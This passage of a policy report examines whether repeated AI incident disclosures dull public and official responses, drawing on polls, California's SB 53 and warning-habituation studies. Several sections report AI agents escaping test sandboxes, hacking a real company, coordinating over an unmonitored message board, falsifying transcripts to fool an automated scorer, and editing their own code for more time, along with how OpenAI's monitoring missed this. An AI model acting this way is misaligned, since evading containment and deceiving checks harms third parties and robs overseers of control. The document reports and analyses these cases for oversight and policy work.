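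News coverage tended to blur this difference. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) used the language of escape, although the test environment had an open connection. Its headline also included the more useful fact that two of the three organizations hadn't noticed the intrusion. *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (Nolan, 2026) introduced the news with "If that sounds familiar". Willison began a later post about a similar incident at Meta with "Stop me if you've heard this one before".

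Those phrases show that the writers had noticed the repetition, but not that they had stopped caring, since both went on to report the incident. Readers might also have had good reason to be less alarmed by Meta's disclosure than by OpenAI's, because a mistake in one company's test settings is easier to fix than a model that escapes on its own.

### Earlier warnings inside OpenAI

The weakest responses to the agents' behaviour came before the public knew about it. OpenAI gives the dates in its technical report and in its summary of that report, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

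In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the board, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the test, according to OpenAI. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the software that hosted the board. OpenAI took the software offline, fixed several weaknesses and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

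The agents had a new board by the next day, and they broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI didn't connect its own agents with the attack until 20 July.

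Part of the problem was that information didn't reach the people who needed it. OpenAI wrote that the leaders who dealt with the crash in July didn't know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant. Barkett and colleagues had warned that AI developers were prone to such failures to pass on information.

The decision on 27 June is harder to explain in that way, because the responders had already traced the alert to agents misusing the board. OpenAI was used to models cheating on tests. It described fighting the cheating as a constant effort and reported that it had patched the vast majority of the cheats it had seen. Staff who had dealt with many harmless cases might easily have taken this for another, which would resemble normalization of deviance. But a single decision isn't enough to establish that OpenAI had once applied a stricter standard and let it weaken, and the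 outside investigators had agreed not to examine how the company had handled the incident.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the outside review was good but contained little about OpenAI's "organizational failures". He suspected that the company had carried on as usual despite red flags.

OpenAI's monitoring systems now page staff when a model does something dangerous. For the most severe alerts, responders have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. On 27 June, the default was to continue the test unless someone found a reason to stop it. The new rule should make it harder for staff to let an activity continue after an ambiguous alert, provided that false alarms don't become so common that staff look for ways around the rule.

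OpenAI also found that its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The company had such monitoring in July but wasn't running it on these tests. In this case, turning it on would have helped more than having more attentive people.

### Responses from July to November

OpenAI expanded its own response in August, when it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, for its latest models intended for release. At the end of the month, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It had also paused some internal work on a coming model, Astra, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. The company attributed its new safeguards partly to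 the attack and partly to Astra's hacking abilities, so the disclosures alone can't explain them.

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it began supporting only after the governor signed it. It wanted the law to cover models still in training or testing, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* noted that Hugging Face's chief executive had called for compulsory disclosure 18 days earlier.

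Some observers doubted OpenAI's motives. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that stricter rules would burden smaller developers and protect established ones from competition, though he added that the rules might be necessary anyway. A Business Insider journalist thought OpenAI was advertising how good its models were at hacking while taking credit for slowing them down. These possible motives make a company's request for regulation weak evidence of alarm. The pause is somewhat better evidence because it delayed OpenAI's own research.

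In Washington, the first reactions didn't slow as the incidents multiplied. Two days after Meta's disclosure, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) sent the company a letter that expressed "serious concern" and questioned its safeguards, its containment and its ability to notice such attacks as they happen. Meta was at least the third company to admit to a break-in within about two weeks, so the quick response suggests that the senator had not become numb to such news.

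The quick response produced few results, however. Mission Local reported on 9 September that members of Congress had demanded key records from OpenAI "to little avail", and that the United States still had no comprehensive federal law on AI. Congress was deadlocked on the subject, according to The Next Web, while the Trump administration was trying to stop states from acting alone.

California's government went further. On 10 August, an official from the emergency office said at a state legislative hearing that the attack hadn't met the reporting threshold. Attorney General Rob Bonta later announced an investigation into the attack. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, which revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

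That order also convened a group of experts, and the state published the resulting recommendations on 18 November. As the governor's office announced in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would:

- have the state set minimum safety standards, in place of the companies;
- require independent testing throughout training, development and use;
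- expand the reporting of safety incidents;
- let the state order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency;
- allow limits on AI systems that design their own successors.

The governor's office cited "dozens of recent incidents" in which models had escaped from tests and exploited weaknesses elsewhere. It used the number of incidents as an argument for acting, which is the opposite of what a desensitization hypothesis predicts.

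These recommendations may not become law. Repeated disclosure alone also can't explain the stronger response. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed a letter calling for a slowdown, a prominent Anthropic researcher resigned in September, and the largest incident kept looking worse. Still, several alarming reports in quick succession didn't prevent a strong official response to AI incidents in 2026.

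Specialists were not desensitized either. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, studies AI risk and was already familiar with models that cheat. Cotra still called the incident "absolutely wild" in a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, and began by listing what had been surprising about it.

### Real victims and staged tests

Models had escaped from sandboxes before. In April, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos broke out of an isolated system after a researcher challenged it to do so. On 20 July, the day before OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, it disclosed that it had paused a different unreleased model after the model escaped and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, an article about the Hugging Face attack, covered each of these earlier escapes in a few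 lines.

Calvin's explanation in that article was that the attack on Hugging Face was the first very large example in which a model had "actually harmed a third party". *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) made a similar point. A few months earlier, METR had reported that models routinely cheated on its hardest tests, but people had sometimes dismissed such examples as contrived. They could not dismiss the attack on Hugging Face that way, because the company had no part in the test.

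An incident with a victim can draw a stronger response than a more serious danger without one. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) consider a demonstration from June 2026 more worrying than OpenAI's incident. Researchers at the University of Toronto had shown that AI models anyone can download could power a worm, a program that spreads itself between devices, and that this worm could adapt as it spread. Yet OpenAI's incident was the one that alarmed people who work on AI policy. If Matias and Zhang are right about the relative danger, those people responded more strongly to the less serious event.

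The fact that the damage was real seems to have mattered more than its extent. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, but nobody was injured, and Arnold and Llerena described the financial harm as limited. The existence of a victim does not fully explain the response either, since Anthropic's incidents involved three outside organizations and Meta's one, but the argument over California's law centred on OpenAI. OpenAI's case was the largest and the one in which the models had defeated their containment.

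A weak response to a system card may therefore have a cause other than desensitization. If people respond mainly to events with victims, a serious finding from a staged test will get little attention whether it is the first such disclosure or the twentieth. Earlier disclosures would not have caused that neglect, although its consequences could be as bad as those of harmful desensitization.

### What SB 53 requires developers to report

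SB 53, officially the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of the most powerful models to report any "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, known as Cal OES. The law recognizes four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and a person is injured or killed as a result;
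- a developer loses control of a model, and a person is injured or killed as a result;
- a catastrophic risk comes true, which means death or serious injury for more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage;
- a model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The fourth kind doesn't require any harm. However, it excludes deception that occurs in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".

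A developer must report an incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report to Cal OES can be very short. It includes the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the model was being used internally, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a legal database. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large developers, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

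Large developers must also send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These are due every three months by default, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* web page, where developers and the public can submit confidential reports.

The public can't obtain incident reports through records requests. Officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but CalMatters (2025) reported that the copies they share may omit details that companies consider trade secrets. From 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report containing only anonymous, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed.

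New York has passed the RAISE Act and Illinois has passed SB 315, both similar to California's law. All three laws rely on transparency, published safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The New York and Illinois laws are stricter in some respects, but Arnold and Llerena found that they define a critical safety incident exactly as California's does. An incident that California's definition excludes is therefore excluded in the other two states as well.

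The European Union's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office. Arnold and Llerena point out that the Act lets the EU share confidential information with other countries that sign a suitable agreement. American officials might therefore learn about an American company's incident from the EU before their own laws require the company to report it.

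### Why California did not treat the attack as reportable

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told the hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". The office later told Mission Local that the legislature hadn't meant SB 53 to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

Three of the four categories clearly didn't apply, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth is open to argument. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion is narrower than that. ExploitGym was designed to test whether a model can hack, not whether it would deceive OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena thought the incident arguably met this part of the definition.

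They were less sure about deception, since in July there was no public information on whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In the review of 26 August, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. But in the cases they saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. A lawyer could argue either way about whether that amounts to getting around the developer's monitoring.

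The last condition, a materially increased catastrophic risk, seemed to Arnold and Llerena the hardest to meet. OpenAI later made it easier to argue that the condition was met when it called the attack a "warning shot" and wrote that current models made loss-of-control incidents possible. Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI published those words, but the office kept to a narrow reading of the law even afterward. That reading is defensible, though a regulator that wanted to pursue the case could have argued for doing so.

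Lack of jurisdiction explains California's response better than numbness does. A numb regulator knows about a problem and has the power to act, but no longer responds. Cal OES had concluded that it lacked that power, at least under the reporting rule. It was also entitled to little information, since a report under SB 53 would have contained far less than OpenAI published voluntarily. The state's attorney general, who had heard the same news, opened an investigation.

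A shortage of staff could also keep an agency from responding to incident reports. Arnold and Llerena warn that states will often lack the resources and expertise to assess national security risks from AI, and that reports are of little use to an agency that can't act on them. The law requires Cal OES to review incident reports from developers but lets it choose whether to review those from the public. If it ignored a serious warning from a member of the public, outsiders would need to know its workload before concluding that it was desensitized.

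Anyone measuring the office's hit rate would also need to know what reports it had received. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with SB 53. Combined annual figures won't settle that question, because a low count could mean few incidents, a narrow definition or companies that don't report. The figures also won't show whether the office responded to the serious cases.

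Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have covered the attack. Wiener also wrote that bill and was running for Congress, so he isn't a neutral judge of it. But the bill would have required annual outside audits, which could have given the state information that didn't depend on a company deciding that its own incident qualified.

### Sorting a larger number of reports

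SB 53's high threshold spares Cal OES from many minor reports, but it can also exclude an incident as serious as this one. The November recommendations and OpenAI's request would both lower the threshold, in different ways, and bring in more of the serious cases along with many trivial ones. Cal OES would then have to sort them or risk the overload seen in banking, where regulators receive huge numbers of suspicious transaction reports.

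The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published a November report on implementing SB 53 (Ziosi, 2026). *Trust but Verify* lists triage, or how officials decide which incident reports to deal with first, among the early choices that will shape California's management of AI risk for years. It also recommends that the state make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. These aims conflict, because the easiest way to avoid missing anything is to collect more than anyone can read. One of the report's authors has since joined Cal OES, so at least one person there has considered how to triage reports.

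*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) includes the policy goal among the seven parts of a reporting system's design. The goal directly affects triage. An office that wants to stop an attack in progress needs a short notice within hours, while one that wants to learn why models misbehave can wait for a longer and more reliable account.

For this reason, Arnold and Llerena propose different timetables for different incidents. A few severe incidents would require an immediate report. For many others, including ones like the Hugging Face attack, developers could send a simple notice first and the details once they had dealt with the emergency, or include them in a periodic report. Officials would receive fewer urgent messages, and the rest would be more likely to need action.

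They also suggest that the duty to report should depend on how much an event would change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. Unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced abilities in biology or hacking, and security failures would all qualify, even if nobody was harmed. The Hugging Face attack would clearly have met that test.

The same test would let officials drop a category of event once they thoroughly understood it and had accounted for it. Used well, this would build recalibration into the rules, because the office would spend less time on familiar, harmless events and more on new ones. But OpenAI wrote in July that it expected attacks by AI agents to become more common. Officials might learn very little from a tenth such attack even if it did more damage than the first, so a rule based on novelty would also need to require reports of incidents above a certain level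 of harm, however familiar.

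## The charge that AI companies cry wolf, and what polls show

Governments were still acting on AI incidents in November 2026, but by then many commentators had stopped believing the companies that warn about AI. These commentators accuse AI developers of crying wolf by announcing dangers that never arrive, for publicity or money. If the public comes to agree, the cry-wolf effect could weaken the response to a true warning.

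Polls do not show Americans losing their fear of AI. On the one question a pollster asked both before and after the events of summer 2026, concern hardly changed, and among liberals it has risen a lot since 2023. Polls also find very little trust in AI companies, but people may distrust a company because they believe its warnings, so this is weaker evidence that the companies cry wolf than it seems.

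### From GPT-2 to September 2026

Critics who accuse AI companies of crying wolf usually start with February 2019, when OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 but declined to release the full model for fear that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse in bulk. OpenAI published a small version first and larger ones over the following months. In November it released the full model and reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

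This warning was a false alarm about GPT-2 itself but an early one about the technology, since people now use much stronger models to write spam and phishing emails. The caution may also have been sincere. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) describes Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, as anxious "to the point of paranoia" about releasing OpenAI's work.

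The most widely heard warnings came in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent four months at Anthropic and previously worked at OpenAI, resigned with a post on X that accused AI developers of "gambling with our lives". He warned that advanced systems could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that the chance of AI killing humanity within ten years was above 10%.

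*We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Coxon's post had 142 million views within about 36 hours. By the next afternoon, several Democrats in Congress had called for action, as had Ted Cruz, a Republican senator known for wanting to beat China in AI, who described the risks as "dangerous and frightening". Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging developers to "pace the frontier", which means coordinating to slow AI progress. He and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for regulation and for independent tests of the most powerful models before release.

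President Trump called talk of AI's risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China, and David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

VandeHei and Allen point out that Amodei had given them similar warnings for years without getting this response. The contrast fits the cry-wolf effect in one respect, because the effect applies to a particular source. Coxon was a new source, and had probably given up a fortune in shares by leaving. But the Hugging Face incident two months earlier could explain the response just as well.

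### The companies' motives

In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an essay for the campaign group Pull The Plug, Jones (2026) calls the September warnings "criti-hype", meaning self-criticism so exaggerated that it advertises the product. Jones recalls years of alarms about lost jobs, extinction and loss of control, and writes that "None of that has come to pass". Jones also raises the suspicion that companies warn of each new catastrophe to help sell shares, and that they want regulation because it would raise their rivals' costs.

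*Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News, makes a more cautious version of this argument. Both companies were preparing to list on the stock market and used the attention to Coxon's post to present themselves as careful leaders of the industry. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained that talk of extinction distracts from existing dangers, such as military AI systems that help kill people.

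Jones's summary was wrong on one point when it appeared in October, because the Hugging Face incident had been a loss of control, though it did far less harm than the catastrophes in the warnings. Jones accepts that rogue AI could build bioweapons or attack vital infrastructure, but argues that constant exaggeration makes those risks harder to take seriously.

Alexander considers the stories about motive "clearly false" and offers three arguments. One is that researchers without a stake in the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists often called the godfathers of AI, now campaign on the danger. The third, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and isn't worried.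 (Hinton worked at Google until 2023, so only Bengio comes close to being a complete outsider.)

Alexander also argues that the leaders held these views before they had companies to promote. Amodei was debating the risk from superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei worried publicly about a race between developers and hoped to get them to cooperate, which is close to what the 2026 essay proposes. Finally, Alexander argues that such plots would be "incredibly dumb" as business strategy.

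These arguments are good evidence that the fear is real and that the companies didn't invent it. They are weaker evidence against the narrower charge that companies choose when and how to express it. Someone who has believed in a danger since 2013 can still talk about it most loudly before a share sale. A request for tests before release doesn't reveal the motive either, because a sincerely worried company would make it, but so might a large company that could afford the tests more easily than a small one.

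If the warnings are meant as advertising, they have not won over the public. VandeHei and Allen describe the companies as in "full panic" over public hostility and afraid that both parties would rush to slow or stop AI. The warnings might still impress investors and business customers. But a company can profit from a true warning, so its motive can't settle whether the danger exists. Newton (2026) takes roughly this view in the subtitle of *The AI warnings are coming from inside the lab*, which describes AI developers as "lousy messengers" whom it would be foolish to ignore.

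### What would count as a false alarm

Whether AI companies have cried wolf depends on what they predicted. If a company withholds a model as too dangerous, a later release can show that the company was wrong about that model, and GPT-2 is the clearest case.

Most of the larger warnings are that future models may become dangerous if developers carry on as they are, so a harmless chatbot in 2026 doesn't refute them. Such a warning would be wrong if models gained the abilities it described, developers took no special precautions and the harm still didn't occur. If developers did take precautions, the absence of harm could mean that the warning worked.

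A probability such as Hubinger's is even harder to refute. Suppose that a reader is undecided between two views, one that the risk of catastrophe is 10% over ten years and the other that it is zero, and gives each a 50% chance of being right. A quiet decade has a 90% chance of happening on the first view and is certain on the second. After ten quiet years, the reader's confidence in the warning should be

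0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 47%

If the risk is spread evenly over the decade, confidence in the warning should still be 49.7% after one quiet year. If the risk grows as models improve, a quiet first year is even weaker evidence against it. So it is a mistake to dismiss the warning because nothing has happened yet.

The critics have a point that a long record of failed warnings should reduce trust. If ten warnings about separate dangers each state a 10% risk and none of the dangers occurs, the same undecided reader's confidence that the warnings were sound should fall from 50% to about 26%. However, the extinction warnings of 2023 and 2026 mostly concern the same future event, so repeating them doesn't add separate predictions that could fail.

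*The Boy Who Cried AI* (Hendershott, 2026), an article in the conservative Crisis Magazine, gives an example of how people judge such records. Hendershott lives in a century-old house on the ocean shore and recalls Al Gore's warnings that the sea would swallow houses like it. The house is still there, but Hendershott adds that its flood insurance has become much more expensive. One surviving house is poor evidence about a slowly growing risk, and insurers, who have money at stake, evidently don't consider the danger imaginary.

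An extinction warning would also be confirmed too late to restore anyone's trust, so readers can judge it only by smaller events along the way. Coxon's warning included one, the arrival of "superhuman systems that can hack anything". People who issue warnings could make them much easier to check by naming more such events, with dates, and by admitting when a date passes without the event happening.

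### The Lemoine effect

*The Lemoine Effect*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an early alarm can do damage even when people are right to dismiss it. Yudkowsky and Soares name the effect after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whom many people ridiculed for claiming that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient. They propose that the most easily alarmed person raises every alarm about AI too early, and that others correctly reject it as overblown. When the technology improves and the concern becomes reasonable, society has already learned not to take it seriously.

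Their examples include a Bing chatbot that wrote about engineering deadly viruses, models from OpenAI and Anthropic that deceived researchers, and a Sakana AI system that tried to edit its own code to get more time for a task. They contrast these cases with science fiction, where a machine's claim to have feelings and deserve rights is a bright red line. In real life, they write, a "dull reddish-brown line" comes first, and companies and governments get used to ignoring it as it slowly turns redder.

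The cry-wolf effect damages the credibility of one source, but the Lemoine effect discredits the subject, so a more credible source wouldn't help. Hendershott describes a broader problem, in which mistaken or dishonest warnings about the climate, the pandemic and cryptocurrency have left people unable to believe anyone. AI companies could do very little about that, however carefully they worded their disclosures.

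The events of 2026 count against the strongest form of the Lemoine effect. Although deception and escape from test environments were familiar subjects by July, often from incidents that people had reasonably treated as minor, the Hugging Face incident and Coxon's resignation still drew strong responses. Yudkowsky and Soares had partly allowed for this, writing that a warning sign would have to be much more blatant to have a major effect. An attack on a real company was more blatant than an edited time limit.

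Their argument may work better for claims that AI is conscious, like the one Lemoine was ridiculed for making. They note that developers responded by training or instructing their models not to claim consciousness, without resolving whether the models were conscious. But this isn't a clear example either, because scientists still disagree about what evidence would justify the alarm.

### Polls before and after the summer of 2026

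Repeated polls are needed to show whether people are becoming less worried. Four organizations have asked Americans the same question more than once.

In April 2025 and March 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked about AI's effect on people's day-to-day lives. It repeated the question for *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September. The March survey had 1,397 respondents, according to HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds*. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports on a yearly survey conducted with Bentley University. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares two waves of interviews, one with 1,330 people between 17 February and 20 March and one with 1,320 between 16 June and 19 July. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares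 poll results from September 2026 with those from 2023.

| Poll | What it asked | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Whether AI will do more good or more harm in your day-to-day life | More harm: 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026), 53% (September 2026) |
| Gallup | Whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts | More harm: 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (2026) |
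| Annenberg Public Policy Center | What impact AI will have on the United States over the next 10 years | Negative: 41.9% (February–March 2026), 39.5% (June–July 2026) |
| YouGov | Whether you are concerned about AI causing the end of humanity | Liberals: 42% (2023), 61% (2026). Conservatives: 45% (2023), 44% (2026) |

Quinnipiac's is the only one of these questions whose last two readings span both the July incident and the September warnings. The share expecting more harm than good barely moved, so by this measure months of alarming news neither numbed people nor alarmed them further. But the question is about daily life, so someone who had become frightened of escaped AI agents in July could reasonably have given the same answer in March and September.

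Quinnipiac's September poll also found that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Even after a summer of news about rogue agents, 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about agents acting on their own.

Annenberg's second wave ended two days before OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, so it gives a baseline for measuring reactions to that and later events. Between the two waves, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview was too risky for general release. Expectations for the country didn't change by a statistically significant amount (the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 7.2 points to a rise of 2.4), but opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 48.9% to 60.6%. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both waves, and a third round with them would show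 how individuals reacted to the later events.

Gallup's polling shows how easy it is to read too much into a decline in concern about AI. The share of respondents who believed that AI does more harm than good fell by nine points between 2023 and 2025. In 2025, that could have looked like fatigue after the extinction warnings of 2023. A year later, the share had risen almost back to its 2023 level, with the biggest increase among adults under 30.

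The YouGov result is difficult to explain by repetition alone. Liberals and conservatives heard much the same warnings for three years, but concern rose by 19 points among liberals and stayed level among conservatives, a difference that a national average would have hidden. Politics is a more likely reason for the gap, since a Republican president was calling the danger a hoax.

Three pollsters have also asked whether AI is moving too fast. The dates are useful, but the questions differ.

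- In February 2026, 63% of 5,119 adults told Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too quickly, as Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, report.
- In May, 71% gave a similar answer to YouGov (2026).
- Between 24 and 28 September, 64% of 2,140 adults told AP-NORC, a polling centre, that AI was developing too fast, according to Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.

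The first and last figures look identical, but Pew offered "not sure" as an answer and 16% chose it. Excluding them raises Pew's figure to 75%. Nearly everybody in AP-NORC's poll picked a speed, so its 64% could mean a small decline since February. The difference could equally come from the polls' different wording, and these two polls aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Poll results can depend heavily on wording. In October 2025, 53% of 1,770 adults told YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In a poll the following summer, described in Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), only 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought extinction from AI likely. The polls questioned different populations in different words, so they don't show that fear halved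 in eight months.

Polls taken just after the September warnings mostly suggest growing concern about AI. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on interviews from 18 to 21 September, found rising concern in the US, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* found the same in Britain. Some of that rise may fade as news coverage declines.

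### Trust in the companies

Americans distrust AI companies, but polls differ on whether that distrust is growing. Pew found that 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, both in August 2024 and in February 2026. In Gallup's survey, trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026, though it remained higher than in 2023 or 2024. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who thought the people leading AI development did not represent their interests rose more sharply, from 37% in April 2025 to 47% in March 2026, mainly because fewer people were undecided.

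In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 73% were worried about human survival. At least 47% must therefore have held both views, so many people evidently fear AI while distrusting the people who warn about it.

That overlap does not mean that people disbelieve the warnings, because the questions were about whether companies behave responsibly or deserve trust in general. A person who accepts that AI might kill everyone has a strong reason to distrust a company that keeps building it. In a September Politico poll, covered in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026), most Americans believed AI leaders' warnings that the technology could destroy humanity.

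A single poll can't show whether belief in the companies' warnings is rising or falling. That belief could fall while concern about AI rises, if people learn about the danger from incidents, journalists and former employees instead of from the companies. To detect this, a pollster would have to ask repeatedly whether people believe a particular warning, and vary whether it comes from a developer, a university or a government.

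### Jobs, daily use and political priorities

Rising concern about AI is weak evidence that people are responding to safety disclosures, because many of them are worried about job loss instead. When Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, job loss was the most common fear in every state, with 64% naming it. In Gallup's survey, the share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 73% in 2025 to 79% in 2026. Quinnipiac found a steeper rise, from 56% to 70%, between April 2025 and March 2026.

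Research!America (2026) has asked people since 2020 to choose between a statement about AI's benefits and one about its risks. By 2026, the share choosing the risks had risen and the share choosing the benefits had fallen. But the risk statement describes threats to a person's quality of life from lost jobs, lost privacy and misuse of data, so the trend doesn't measure how people react to a model that deceives its developer.

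Everyday use may also reassure people who find chatbots helpful, while making others worry that chatbots will replace them. In the poll that SmarterArticles cites, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, even though most respondents feared for humanity. SmarterArticles describes readers who hear a researcher's warning about extinction and open a chatbot within the hour. This behavior is consistent with taking the warning seriously, because the warning concerns future systems and the reader is using a current one for an everyday task such as writing an email.

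Concern about AI also does not necessarily become a political priority. In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters placed AI among their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not place AI among those issues. They may have become used to the idea, but they may also have had more immediate problems or seen nothing they could do. The Associated Press interviewed Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, for Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). He worried first about losing work to self-driving trucks and then brought up the killer robots in *Terminator*. He expected AI to keep evolving and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

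## Browser security warnings and hospital alarms

Researchers studying computer security warnings and hospital alarms have measured whether the same person responds less to a tenth warning than to a first. Opinion polls can't show this, but in these settings a machine can record each alert and what the person did next.

Repetition weakens people's response to warnings. In one three-week experiment, people initially obeyed 87% of the serious warnings, but those whose warnings always looked the same obeyed 55% by the end. But repetition only partly explains why people ignore warnings. Users obeyed more than 90% of one kind of browser warning and fewer than a third of another. In hospitals, so few alarms need action that it is reasonable for staff to respond somewhat slowly.

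### How the brain responds to a repeated warning

When people see an image again, parts of the brain respond less strongly than they did the first time. Neuroscientists call this *repetition suppression* and treat it as a sign of habituation. They observe it with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which estimates how active each part of the brain is from changes in blood oxygen. One explanation is that nerve cells need time to recover after firing. Another is that the brain predicts what it will see and responds less when the prediction is correct.

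Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020), in *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, scanned 22 people while they looked at security warnings and ordinary screenshots of programs such as Microsoft Word. Each participant saw 20 warnings and 20 screenshots six times each, in random order. Activity in the brain's visual areas kept falling through the sixth showing. New screenshots still drew a stronger response than the last showing of a repeated one, so tiredness alone doesn't explain the decline.

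The warnings produced more activity than the screenshots in a brain region associated with anxiety, but the region's response to both faded at about the same rate. People evidently habituate to a warning even when its subject is alarming.

These images appeared every few seconds, unlike warnings in ordinary computer use. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues spread the exposure over a five-day working week. They scanned each of 15 people at the same time every day while a camera tracked their eyes. Participants saw 20 warnings that always looked the same and 20 that changed by gaining a symbol, turning red, wobbling or growing larger.

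Brain activity and eye movements both showed a decline in attention. Participants' eyes stopped at an average of 9.1 points on each warning on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline, and the scans showed no significant recovery by the fifth day. Attention to warnings that changed in appearance declined more slowly but didn't recover any better overnight.

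Vance, Kirwan and colleagues argue in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, an earlier report on the same experiment, that habituation is an automatic response and not a sign of carelessness. If so, telling people to pay more attention is unlikely to help much. According to the Fox School of Business (2017), Kirwan also concludes that habituation "isn't necessarily bad", because the brain has no reason to devote its full resources to everything.

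Attention is also an imperfect guide to behaviour. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings* (Zaaba, Lim et al., 2021) reviews a study in which the time people spent on a repeated message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures. But someone who has already read a message doesn't need 15 seconds to read it again, and may still obey it.

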